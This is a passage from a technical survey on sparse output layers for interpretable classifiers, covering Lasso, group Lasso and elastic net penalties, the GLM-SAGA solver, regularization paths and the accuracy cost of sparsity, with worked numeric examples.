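A group can also contain all the weights of a subnetwork. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) gives each input its own small network and adds up their outputs. When the penalty sets all of one network's weights to zero, its input no longer affects the prediction. In *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, Dinh and Ho (2020) instead group the connections from each input to the first layer of an ordinary network. They point out that the Lasso is poorly suited to removing inputs, because an input is removed only when all of its connections are zero, and the Lasso does nothing to make them reach zero together. Both methods select raw inputs, which helps if the inputs are meaningful table columns. A single pixel means little, so for photographs it makes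 more sense to select among the features at the output layer.

The third option is to group features by meaning. Statisticians often represent one categorical variable with several columns, such as one each for black, brown and white wings. *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net* (2024) notes that the Lasso may keep any subset of these columns, leaving the user unsure whether wing colour matters. The group Lasso keeps all of them or none. Yuan and Lin point out that the Lasso's selection can also change when someone encodes the same variable differently, for example by comparing each colour with the average instead of with black. Their group Lasso gives the same result under either encoding.

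### Both rules on one matrix

Suppose a classifier has three features and three classes, and training without a penalty gives the weights in the second column below. Each feature matters mainly for one class.

| Feature | Weights for classes 1, 2, 3 | Lasso, threshold 0.10 | Row length | Group Lasso by row, threshold 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.504 | 0.083, 0.008, 0.007 |
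| B | 0.04, 0.45, 0.05 | 0, 0.35, 0 | 0.455 | 0.003, 0.034, 0.004 |
| C | 0.05, 0.06, 0.40 | 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.408 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Features per class** | 3 | 1 | | 2 |
| **Total features used** | 3 | 3 | | 2 |

The Lasso leaves one feature per class, but all three features still need interpreting. The group Lasso deletes C, which leaves two features to interpret, but A and B keep their links to every class, including links as small as 0.003. Class 3 also loses the only feature that supported it strongly.

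The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.42 are not comparable, since one applies to single weights and the other to whole rows. It is better to compare how much each added weight increases $P$. Under either penalty, the first weight of 0.30 in an empty row adds 0.30. A second weight of 0.30 in the same row adds another 0.30 under the Lasso, but only 0.12 under the group Lasso, because the length of the row grows from 0.30 to 0.42. Under the group Lasso, a feature that one class already uses therefore adds less to $P$ when other classes use it too. As a result, the group Lasso limits the total number of features used, while the Lasso limits the number of non-zero weights and hence the features per class.

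A strong enough Lasso also deletes whole rows. At a threshold of 0.42, it would delete C as well, leaving one weight each for A and B. But it deletes a row only when every weight in that row falls below the threshold, so a feature that is important to only one of 200 classes stays in the model.

The example treats each row's unpenalized weights as given. In a real classifier, adding the same number to all of a feature's weights shifts every class score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many sets of weights give the same predictions. Simon and colleagues prove that the group Lasso picks the set in which each row averages zero. Every surviving feature therefore has positive weights for some classes and negative weights for others, and anyone reading the layer has to interpret both.

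Vincent and Hansen (2012), in *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification*, counted both features and non-zero weights in models fitted to real data. One task was to identify which of 50 people had written an Amazon review, using 10,000 text features. The Lasso's error was about 40%, while the group Lasso's was below 20%. The group Lasso also did better with fewer features on two medical datasets, but its models had more non-zero weights. On the reviews, it reached about 82% accuracy with roughly 1,000 features. Each feature has a weight for every author, so the model has about 1,000 weights per author and 50,000 in total, far too many for anyone to read.

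The large gain in accuracy may not carry over to other data. The dataset had only 1,500 reviews, so each author had few examples for selecting features separately. In simulations, Vincent and Hansen found that the Lasso predicted best when the classes differed in very few features, and the group Lasso when most features differed across all classes. Bird concepts such as "needle-shaped bill" distinguish only a handful of species, so they seem closer to the case that favours the Lasso.

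### Combining the two

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, charge for both rows and single weights:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_g \lVert w_g \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_i|$$

For uncorrelated features, the solution has two steps. The Lasso's rule first reduces every weight by $\lambda_2$. The group Lasso's rule then shortens what is left of each row by $\lambda_1$ or deletes the row.

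To see how this differs from a stronger Lasso, we add a feature D to the matrix. Its weights are (0.35, 0.35, 0.05), so it supports two classes. We set $\lambda_2$ to 0.10 and $\lambda_1$ to 0.32.

| Feature | After the Lasso step | Length | After the group step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.08, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0.35, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 0.03, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.354 | 0.024, 0.024, 0 |

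The combined penalty keeps D and removes C, even though C's largest weight (0.40) was larger than D's (0.35). A plain Lasso strong enough to remove C would have removed D too. The combined penalty tends to keep features that several classes share, but it can still set a shared feature's weights to zero for the classes where it is irrelevant.

Combining the two penalties adds a second setting to tune. Vincent and Hansen describe the mix with a single number, the share that goes to the Lasso. On data from 18 types of tissue sample, they considered a share of 0.25 a reasonable compromise, with low error and fewer non-zero weights than the group Lasso. The same penalty can also be applied to a network's first layer, with one group for each input, as in the "sparse-input neural networks" that Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) describe in *Interpretability and Explainability*. The group term removes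 inputs, and the Lasso term removes some of the connections of those that remain.

### The weights that survive are too small

Both penalties shrink the weights they keep. In the matrix, the Lasso reduces A's main weight from 0.50 to 0.40, and the group Lasso reduces it to 0.083. Tibshirani's example shows the effect on real data. He predicted the level of a blood marker for prostate cancer from eight clinical measures, and the Lasso kept three. His search for the best subset of measures chose the same three and fitted them without a penalty, so its weights are the ones that refitting the Lasso's selection would give.

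| Measure | All eight, no penalty | Lasso | The chosen three, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer volume | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Prostate weight | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Invasion of the seminal vesicles | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Each of the other five | −0.15 to 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The Lasso lowered the three weights by similar amounts, between 0.13 and 0.16, so the smaller weights shrank by a much larger fraction. As a result, cancer volume appears to matter 5.6 times as much as prostate weight in the Lasso model, but only 2.6 times as much after refitting. Before comparing the sizes of weights in a sparse output layer, it helps to know whether its developers refitted them.

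Another remedy is to give each weight or group its own price. Dinh and Ho first train without this adjustment, obtaining initial weights $\hat w_g$, and then train again with the penalty

$$P(W) = \sum_g \frac{\lVert w_g \rVert_2}{\lVert \hat w_g \rVert_2^{\,\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number. Groups that were long in the first round become cheap, and groups that were short become expensive. Take single weights of 0.30 and 0.08 again, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Their thresholds are $0.01/0.30 = 0.033$ and $0.01/0.08 = 0.125$. The larger weight falls only to 0.267, compared with 0.20 under the plain Lasso, and the smaller one still becomes zero.

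Dinh and Ho prove that, with enough data, their method keeps all the relevant inputs and drops all the others with high probability. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and it assumes that a network of the same form generated the data. This kind of assumption is unrealistic for the output layer of a large image classifier, so the method is only a way to reduce shrinkage there.

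### Choosing among correlated features

Suppose "black wings" and "black tail" have the same value in every training photograph, and their weights in the score for "crow" must add up to 0.40. Any split of the 0.40 between them gives the same predictions.

| Weights on wings and tail | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
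| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The Lasso penalty is the same for all three, so the data and the penalty together do not determine which one training produces. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves this for any two identical features. When features are very similar but not identical, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps depends on small chance variations in the data.

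Named concepts can easily be exact duplicates of each other. Koh and colleagues' cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, so "black wings" and "black tail" have identical labels if every species has both or neither. Training a layer on those labels then provides no basis for selecting one concept over the other.

The squared penalty has a clear minimum at equal weights. Zou and Hastie's elastic net therefore adds it to the Lasso:

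$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \sum_i w_i^2$$

For a single weight the rule becomes

$$w = \text{sign}(z)\,\frac{\max(|z| - \lambda_1,\ 0)}{1 + \lambda_2}$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, a weight of 0.08 still becomes exactly zero, while 0.30 becomes 0.133 instead of 0.20. Zou and Hastie consider this shrinking the weights twice, so they multiply the final weights by $1 + \lambda_2$, which restores the 0.20.

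Identical features now receive identical weights. For similar features in linear regression, Zou and Hastie prove that two weights of the same sign can differ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The square root is 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99, so closely related features must have similar weights. The guarantee becomes weak if $\lambda_2$ is small, and in practice it can be very small. Wong and colleagues chose the elastic net for their sparse layers partly because correlated features should enter the model together. But when they timed their solver, they set the mix to 99% Lasso, which makes $\lambda_2$ about a hundredth of $\lambda_1$. With a setting like that, features that are similar but not identical can still end up with quite different weights.

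The elastic net also leaves more terms in the sum, since it keeps both "wings" and "tail" where the Lasso would keep one. A researcher who wants five features per class may not want two of them to be nearly the same. Some of the concept pipelines avoid this conflict by merging near-duplicate concepts before training.

Grouping by row does not solve the problem, because the group Lasso can split a combined row between two identical features in many ways without changing the total penalty. Simon and colleagues give a grouped version of the elastic net that adds the squared penalty to the row lengths. Putting wings and tail into one group would also work, but it requires knowing in advance that they belong together.

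### Selections that change with the data

A feature whose unpenalized weight is near the threshold can enter or leave the model after a small change in the training data. With a threshold of 0.10, an unpenalized weight of 0.09 in one sample becomes 0, while a weight of 0.11 in another becomes 0.01. The two models then use different features even though their predictions are nearly the same. Refitting increases the difference between the weights, because it raises the 0.01 back to about 0.11 and leaves the other at 0.

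Tibshirani tested how stable the selection was by generating 200 artificial samples from the prostate data and fitting the Lasso to each. Only cancer volume and invasion of the seminal vesicles had coefficients whose middle 90% of values excluded zero. The Lasso had chosen a third measure, prostate weight, but its coefficient was zero or negative in at least 5% of the samples.

The Lasso was meant to be more stable than a search for the best subset, which either keeps a feature at full weight or drops it, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model. The Lasso shrinks weights gradually toward zero, which makes its predictions steadier, but a small change in the data can still change which features it keeps.

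More data helps the Lasso find the right features with the right signs only when relevant and irrelevant features have low correlation, according to the theory summarized in the lecture slides *Sparse methods for machine learning*. Named concepts often violate this condition, since colours, shapes and habitats tend to occur together in the same species.

A practical remedy is to refit the model on many resampled versions of the training data and record how often each feature appears. Features that appear nearly every time are safer to report than those that appear in half the fits. Resampling can also reveal features that substitute for each other. If "black wings" and "black tail" each appear in about half the fits but rarely together, they probably carry the same information.

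### What a chosen feature tells the reader

Two teams could train equally accurate crow detectors on different halves of the same set of photographs. One model might put a weight of 0.40 on "black wings" and zero on "black tail", and the other might do the reverse. Each model's weights correctly show how it calculates the score, but someone reading the first model's weights might wrongly conclude that tails are irrelevant to recognizing crows. A zero weight means that the model's sum leaves out the feature, which may still be just as informative as one the sum includes.

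The choice also affects predictions when the two features disagree. If a branch hides the tail in a new photograph, the tail concept may drop to zero. The second model's crow score then falls by up to 0.40, while the first model's stays the same. Correcting the tail concept by hand would likewise change only the second model's prediction. This difference does not show up in accuracy on the training photographs, because the two concepts always agreed there.

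In science, the list of selected features may be the main result. Zou and Hastie developed the elastic net with gene data in mind, where a study may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 patients. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated, so Lasso might select only one of them. A biologist who treated that gene as the cause would overlook the rest of the pathway.

The same problem affects audits. Suppose a skin-lesion model has a zero weight on "dark skin" but keeps a concept for the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings. If that contrast varies with skin tone, the predictions will too. An auditor who checked only for a non-zero weight on "dark skin" would miss this dependence.

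## Fitting a sparse output layer on frozen features

The threshold rules for the Lasso and the elastic net apply when the features are fixed. The most common way to fix them is to train the network first and then freeze it. Researchers then run every training image through the frozen network once, save and rescale the features, and fit only the output layer, usually with an elastic net penalty. Wong and colleagues do this with unnamed features, and Oikarinen and colleagues do it with named concepts.

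Storing the features also saves time, because anyone who wants to try another penalty strength can reuse them. When Oikarinen and colleagues built their concept models on a single graphics processor, a full run took up to 20 hours, mostly to compute and store the outputs of the network and of CLIP. Once these were stored, learning the model took less than four hours on every dataset.

### Why freeze the network and rescale the features

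With frozen features, each class score is a weighted sum of known numbers, which makes the training objective convex. This means that between any two settings of the weights, the objective never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. As a result, a setting that no small change can improve is the best possible.

The problem loses this property when the features are trained too. Suppose a network has one feature, $f = vx$, and one output weight $w$, and the correct score is $x$. The error is smallest when $wv = 1$, for example at $w = v = 1$ or at $w = v = -1$. Halfway between these two solutions, $w$ and $v$ are both zero and the model predicts zero for every $x$. Training could end up at either solution, depending on where it started.

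On frozen features, the elastic net's squared penalty also guarantees a single optimal set of weights. Two teams using the same features, data and penalty should therefore get the same output layer with any software, if they run it to convergence.

Rescaling gives every feature an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training images. The elastic net needs this common scale for the same reason as the plain Lasso. The model must rescale new images' features with the same averages and standard deviations. De Santis and colleagues rescale their concept values partly because their solver assumes rescaled inputs.

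The penalty is then fair in that features with equal weights receive the same penalty and vary the score equally across the training set. This can mislead someone who reads the weights. For example, two concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0) might both have a weight of 0.30 after rescaling, though one appears in half of the photographs and the other in 1% of them. The presence of the common concept raises the score by 0.60 compared with its absence. The presence of the rare concept raises it by about 3.0, because its standard deviation is only 0.1.

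Some features need a different rescaling. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features whose raw values span several orders of magnitude, but each feature is zero for many texts. It divides each feature by its root-mean-square value without subtracting the mean, so zeros stay zero.

### How GLM-SAGA works

Ordinary training software handles the absolute-value penalty badly because its steps overshoot zero. Suppose a weight of 0.001 has no effect on the error, the penalty has a slope of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step moves the weight by 0.01 towards zero, so it jumps to −0.009, then back to 0.001, and never becomes exactly zero. Gradually lowering the learning rate makes the jumps smaller, but this is slow. Wong and colleagues cite a case where fitting one layer at one penalty strength took about four hours.

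The standard package for smaller problems, glmnet, avoids the jumps by solving for one weight at a time. Each update depends on the one before, so a graphics processor, which is fast because it does many calculations at once, is of little help. Wong and colleagues therefore wrote GLM-SAGA, which updates all the weights together. (GLM stands for generalized linear model, and SAGA is an existing optimization method.)

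For every training image $i$, the solver stores a residual $a'_i$, which is the prediction minus the target the last time it used that image. It also stores an average gradient, $g_{\text{avg}}$, the direction in which the error rises fastest according to all the stored residuals. Everything starts at zero. With $x_i$ for the features of image $i$, $y_i$ for its target, $\beta$ for the weights and $\beta_0$ for the constant, each round goes as follows:

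1. Draw a batch $B$ of images and calculate their new residuals, $a_i = x_i^\top \beta + \beta_0 - y_i$.
2. Turn the new residuals into a gradient for the batch, $g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} a_i x_i$.
3. Do the same with the stored residuals, $g' = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} a'_i x_i$.
4. Move the weights by the corrected gradient, $\beta \leftarrow \beta - \gamma\,(g - g' + g_{\text{avg}})$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The constant moves in the same way.
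5. Apply the elastic net's threshold rule to every weight, but not to the constant.
6. Replace the stored residuals of the batch with the new ones, and update the average, $g_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow g_{\text{avg}} + \frac{|B|}{n}(g - g')$, where $n$ is the number of training images.

These formulas are for linear regression. A classifier has one residual per class for each image. The residual is the predicted probability minus one for the correct class and the predicted probability for every other class.

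The correction in step 4 removes most of the noise that comes from using a small batch. Suppose that for one weight, the stored gradient averages 0.20 over all images but 0.50 over the images in this batch, which are unusual. The batch's new gradient is 0.45. Ordinary gradient descent would use 0.45, which mostly reflects the unusual batch. GLM-SAGA uses $0.45 - 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.15$, which is the average over all images adjusted by the change in this batch's gradient. As the weights settle, new and stored residuals become nearly equal, so the noise fades even if the learning rate stays the same. Less noise helps sparsity because a noisy gradient can keep pushing a useless weight away from zero.

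Storing residuals instead of gradients makes the method feasible on ImageNet. A layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million weights, so storing a gradient for each of the 1.3 million images would take over 10 terabytes. The residuals are 1,000 numbers per image, or about 5 gigabytes in all, and the solver can compute the gradients from the residuals and the features.

The threshold rule in step 5 is

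$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \dfrac{\beta - \lambda_1}{1 + \lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta > \lambda_1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\beta + \lambda_1}{1 + \lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta < -\lambda_1 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda_1 = \gamma\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2 = \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$. Here $\lambda$ is the overall strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ is the Lasso's share of it, usually 0.99. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold $\lambda_1$ is 0.0099. A weight of 0.005 becomes zero, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.040. If the larger weight is useful, the next gradient steps push it up again, and it settles where the push and the threshold balance.

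The paper mistakenly prints the second condition as $\beta < \lambda_1$, omitting the minus sign before $\lambda_1$. The printed formula would turn the weight of 0.005 into 0.015, and would set a weight to zero only if it equalled exactly $\lambda_1$ or $-\lambda_1$. Wong and colleagues report sparse layers, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in their code.

The existing proof of fast convergence also doesn't strictly apply to Wong and colleagues' solver, because the solver has to handle the squared penalty in the threshold step in order to store only residuals. They found that it converged well anyway. It normally stops when the weights and constants change by less than 0.0001 in one update. For ImageNet, where batches vary more, it stops when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for over five passes through the data.

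Stopping a solver too early can inflate the number of selected features without hurting accuracy. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (2026) compares several solvers for the plain Lasso. On one dataset with a weak penalty, a SAGA solver returned 2,392 non-zero weights and a solver called Celer returned 631, although both were about 98% accurate. Celer also reached a lower training loss, so most of SAGA's extra weights probably remained because it had not converged.

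### From the all-zero layer downwards

Nobody knows in advance which penalty strength gives a readable layer, so GLM-SAGA fits a whole series of them, called a regularization path. It starts at the smallest penalty that keeps every weight at zero. For linear regression with $N$ examples, this is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_j \frac{1}{N\alpha}\left|\sum_i x_{ij}\, y_i\right|$$

The sum, divided by $N$, measures how quickly the error would fall if the weight of feature $j$ moved away from zero. The weight becomes nonzero only if this rate exceeds $\lambda\alpha$, the slope of the penalty at zero. At $\lambda_{\max}$, the weight of the most useful feature is still zero, but any smaller $\lambda$ would make it nonzero.

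The solver then lowers $\lambda$ to a thousandth of $\lambda_{\max}$ in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each value is about 7% below the last. Each fit starts from the weights of the previous one (a "warm start") and usually needs little computation, because neighbouring solutions are similar.

The path also shows the order in which features enter each class. Wong and colleagues suggest using this order to measure feature importance, and in the examples they inspected, the early features appeared to match the class better than the late ones. When features are closely correlated, though, which one enters first may depend on small chance variations in the training data.

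They timed GLM-SAGA against glmnet on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-50. Each had to fit a path of 100 layers.

| Training images | glmnet on a six-core processor | GLM-SAGA on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 3,000 | 25 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 5,000 | 58 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 50,000 | 776 minutes | 33 minutes |

The two programs ran on different hardware, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in runtime is due to the algorithms. The growth in runtime is a better comparison. With fifty times as many images, glmnet took nearly 400 times as long, while GLM-SAGA took less than four times as long. The full path for ImageNet took about six hours.

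### Whether GLM-SAGA is still the usual solver

GLM-SAGA appears to be a common solver for fitting concept bottleneck models with an elastic net. Srivastava and colleagues used it in 2024, as did De Santis and colleagues and *CI-CBM* in 2026. It is also easy to adopt, since the *glm_saga* package on PyPI requires only PyTorch.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* trains its detectors with ordinary gradient descent on small batches, applying a threshold step after each update. This is GLM-SAGA without the stored residuals, and it was fast enough to run without a graphics processor. An earlier attempt used Adam, the optimizer that most neural networks use, with a Lasso penalty, but the number of non-zero weights stayed high however strong the penalty was.

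GLM-SAGA thresholds each weight separately, so it can't remove a feature from all classes at once. *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net* (Yang and Hastie, 2024) presents adelie, a package that can do this by fitting a regularization path for the group Lasso or the grouped elastic net. In the paper's benchmarks, adelie ran 3 to 10 times faster than the next fastest package.

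Some recent concept models don't use a sparsity penalty. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a few expert labels with an image-text model to get more accurate concepts, and its stated training objective for the output layer has no penalty term.

### Choosing the penalty strength

To choose one of the 100 layers on the path, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that data is within 5% of the best. They call this threshold illustrative and expect others to adapt it. The rule limits the loss of accuracy but not the number of terms in the sum, so the sum may still be too long to read.

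Researchers building concept models more often choose $\lambda$ to reach a target number of non-zero weights per class. Oikarinen and colleagues aim for an average of 25 to 35, which they found still gave interpretable decisions and good accuracy. *CI-CBM* allows 35 to 55. Both ranges are far above the five features per class that some researchers recommend for human readers.

Srivastava and colleagues set an exact average number of features per class, such as five, so that they can compare methods at equal length. They go down the path until a layer reaches the target, take the layer with the closest count, and delete its smallest weights until the average is exact. Classes can still differ in how many features they use, since two classes with one and nine features also average five.

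*Concept Flow Models* (2026) recommends the elastic net for practical use, particularly when many concepts are available for a decision. The paper leaves it out of the main experiments, where the aim was to control the number of concepts directly. A penalty controls that number only indirectly, so the same $\lambda$ can leave ten nonzero weights per class on one dataset and a hundred on another.

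### What sparsity costs in accuracy

On ImageNet, the sparse layer that Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 reached 72.24% accuracy, compared with 74.03% for the dense layer. The loss is small partly because their selection rule rejects layers that lose much accuracy. It is more surprising that 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach this accuracy.

Oikarinen and colleagues later fitted sparse layers to ordinary networks on five datasets, with 25 to 35 weights per class. The cost varied widely.

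| Images to classify | What the network had learned from | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% |
| Birds (CUB) | Birds | 76.70% | 75.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with captions (CLIP) | 88.80% | 82.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Images with captions (CLIP) | 70.10% | 58.34% |
| Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet | 48.56% | 38.46% |

The loss was below 2 points when the network had trained on the same task and between 6 and 12 points when it had not. This is probably because training on a task produces features suited to its classes, so each class needs only a few. A network trained on other images may have to combine many features to recognize the same class. The comparison is imperfect because the dense CIFAR results come from an earlier paper.

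The loss in accuracy is not always small, even when the sparse layer is fitted for the task the network was trained on. Wong and colleagues trained a network on ten types of scene, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.30% to 77.40% with a sparse layer. The loss also depends on the features. On CIFAR-100 and Places365, the concept layers of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 65.13% and 43.68% accuracy, well above sparse layers on unnamed features with the same number of weights per class.

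Wong and colleagues compared sparse and dense output layers on Wikipedia comments, using two language models and six kinds of abusive comment. The sparse layers they selected were more accurate in only one of the twelve cases, where accuracy on insults rose from 72.72% with the dense layer to 77.14% with the sparse one. In the worst case, accuracy on threats fell from 77.49% to 68.96%. Wong and colleagues still write that sparse layers with fewer than ten features could generalize better than dense ones on these comments. Less sparse layers on the same regularization paths may have done better than the ones they selected.

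*CI-CBM* provides a clearer case where sparsity helped. It studies classifiers that learn new classes in phases and can't keep the old training images. To keep each old class in training, the method creates stand-ins by taking the features of images from the most similar new class and shifting them so that their average matches the old class's average. The researchers compared sparse and dense output layers by their average accuracy over all phases.

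| Dataset | Phases | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The sparse layer did better in five of the six settings, though the differences on CIFAR-100 are tiny. The researchers suggest that a dense layer fits quirks of the stand-ins that real images don't share. But the advantage shrank on both datasets as the number of phases increased. If their explanation were right, we might expect the advantage to grow, since more of the classes are then stand-ins. The sparse layers also kept a larger share of their weights with more phases, which may partly explain the decrease. The result comes from training on partly artificial data, so it is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers.

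### How much the largest weights explain

On ImageNet, the ten largest weights per class describe the sparse layer far better than the dense one. Wong and colleagues ran the same test on other tasks, first with only the top features and then without them, using the top five features for text.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top only | Dense: without top | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: without top |
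|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Ten types of scene | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Severely toxic comments | 71.53% | 50.00% | 50.14% | 67.57% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The dense and sparse layers differ most in the sentiment classifier. Using only its top five features, the dense layer did little better than guessing, and removing them barely reduced its accuracy, so a list of those five would describe almost none of what the layer does. The sparse layer kept its full accuracy with five features and fell to near chance without them.

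The test is easier for a sparse layer because ten features may be a third or half of those it uses for a class, but only 0.5% of those a dense layer uses. The result is just as relevant to a reader who can look at only ten features, since those ten still describe the sparse layer much better than the dense one.

The other two rows show limits to the finding. On the ten types of scene, the dense layer's top ten features were enough to match its full accuracy, so a short list can sometimes describe a dense layer's predictions. But the layer did nearly as well without those ten, which means many other features carried the same information. On severely toxic comments, the top five features were not enough for the sparse layer either.

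The accuracy of exactly 50.00% may mean that the classifier gave every comment the same label, since half of the test comments were toxic. Most comments in the original data are harmless, so the constant in the output layer probably favours that label. Five features may be too few to outweigh the constant, even if they distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. Refitting the constant after removing the other features would show whether this is the reason.

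## Training the features and the penalty together

The features of a frozen network were not trained for a sparse output layer. If the network and a penalized output layer train together, the features can change so that each output needs only a few of them. For example, two weak cues for a species can merge into one strong feature. But the training problem is then no longer convex, and the penalty can lose its effect, because the network can scale up its features while the output weights shrink.

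### Why rescaling defeats the penalty

Suppose a feature has a value of 0.5 in some photograph and a weight of 2 for one class, so it adds 1 to the score. Training can multiply the feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10. The product of 5 and 0.2 is still 1, so no prediction changes, but the Lasso penalty on this weight falls tenfold. Repeated rescaling can bring the penalty close to zero while every feature stays in use. The group Lasso has the same weakness, since dividing all of a feature's weights by 10 also divides the length of the group by 10.

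This change is easy in most networks because their units typically apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a unit's incoming weights and constant grow tenfold, so does its output. A feature that must lie between 0 and 1, such as the estimated probability of a red beak, can grow much less.

In *GRIP2*, Zou and Tian (2026) describe the problem for group penalties. Their method selects inputs, so the penalty acts on the first layer, and training can shrink those weights while enlarging the later ones. They prevent this with a squared penalty on the later layers, minimizing

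$$E + \lambda \sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert_2^{\,a} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \lVert \theta_{\text{deep}} \rVert_2^2$$

where $E$ is the prediction error, $w_j$ holds the first-layer weights of input $j$, $\theta_{\text{deep}}$ holds all the weights after the first layer, and $a$ is at most 1. With $a = 1$ the middle term is the group Lasso. If the Lasso acts on the output layer instead, the squared penalty belongs on the layers that compute the features.

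A network with a single feature shows how the two penalties balance. The feature is $vx$, its output weight is $w$, and the predictions depend only on the product $c = wv$. The total penalty is $\lambda |w| + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} v^2$. With $\lambda = \gamma = 1$ and $c = 1$, it is 1.5 at $v = w = 1$ but 50.1 after multiplying the feature by 10, so rescaling no longer pays. The cheapest split for any positive $c$ costs

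$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\lambda^2 \gamma)^{1/3}\, c^{2/3}$$

A contribution eight times as large therefore incurs only four times the penalty, whereas the Lasso on a fixed feature would give it eight times the penalty. Weak features are thus penalized more heavily relative to their contributions. The penalty on a contribution also depends on $\gamma$, so changing the squared penalty on the earlier layers also changes the sparsity of the output layer.

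Another remedy is to normalize the features throughout training, so that each keeps an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Multiplying a feature by 10 then has no effect, because the normalization cancels it. Standard normalization layers usually then multiply each feature by a learned factor, which brings the problem back unless the designer removes or penalizes that factor.

Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, fix the scale of the weights instead. After every gradient step, they rescale each unit's incoming weights and constant to a combined length of one, then apply the group Lasso's threshold rule to its outgoing weights. With ReLU, the network can still represent the same functions, because the outgoing weights can absorb any scale. They prove that, up to rescaling, the best solutions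 are the same as under a particular penalty on the incoming and outgoing weights together.

Kulick and colleagues, who aim to compress networks rather than explain them, found that when a single penalty covered all layers at once, units tended to disappear "in an avalanche" as soon as the penalty took effect. They therefore remove units from one layer at a time. In their tests, this gave a wider range of usable penalty strengths and fewer collapses, with similar accuracy.

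### Getting to exactly zero

Even with the scale under control, ordinary training rarely removes a feature completely. In *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data*, Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak (2020) note that gradient descent on a deep network generally fluctuates around solutions with many small but non-zero weights. The steps move weights back and forth across zero, as they do with frozen features. GLM-SAGA's method of reducing the noise does not work here, because its stored average gradient was computed from feature values that are out of date once the network changes.

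Researchers therefore add a separate operation that sets weights to exactly zero. A proximal step applies the threshold rule after each gradient step, so a weight or group below the threshold becomes zero but can return if a later gradient step moves it past the threshold. Truncation sets everything below a chosen cutoff to zero. Pruning keeps a chosen number of the largest groups and deletes the rest. Truncation and pruning both treat small weights as unimportant, which is only safe if the features have comparable scales.

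### One subnetwork per input

*Sparse Neural Additive Model* applies the group Lasso to a network whose final sum is readable by construction. Each input $x_j$ has its own subnetwork $h_j$ with weights $\Theta_j$, and the prediction is the sum of the subnetworks' outputs plus a constant $\beta$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\ \sum_j h_j(x_j, \Theta_j) + \beta\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \Theta_j \rVert_2$$

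where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. Each group contains all the weights of one subnetwork, so the penalty can remove an input completely. A reader can plot each remaining $h_j$ as a curve that shows how its input raises or lowers the prediction. If every subnetwork consists of a single weight, the model is the ordinary Lasso.

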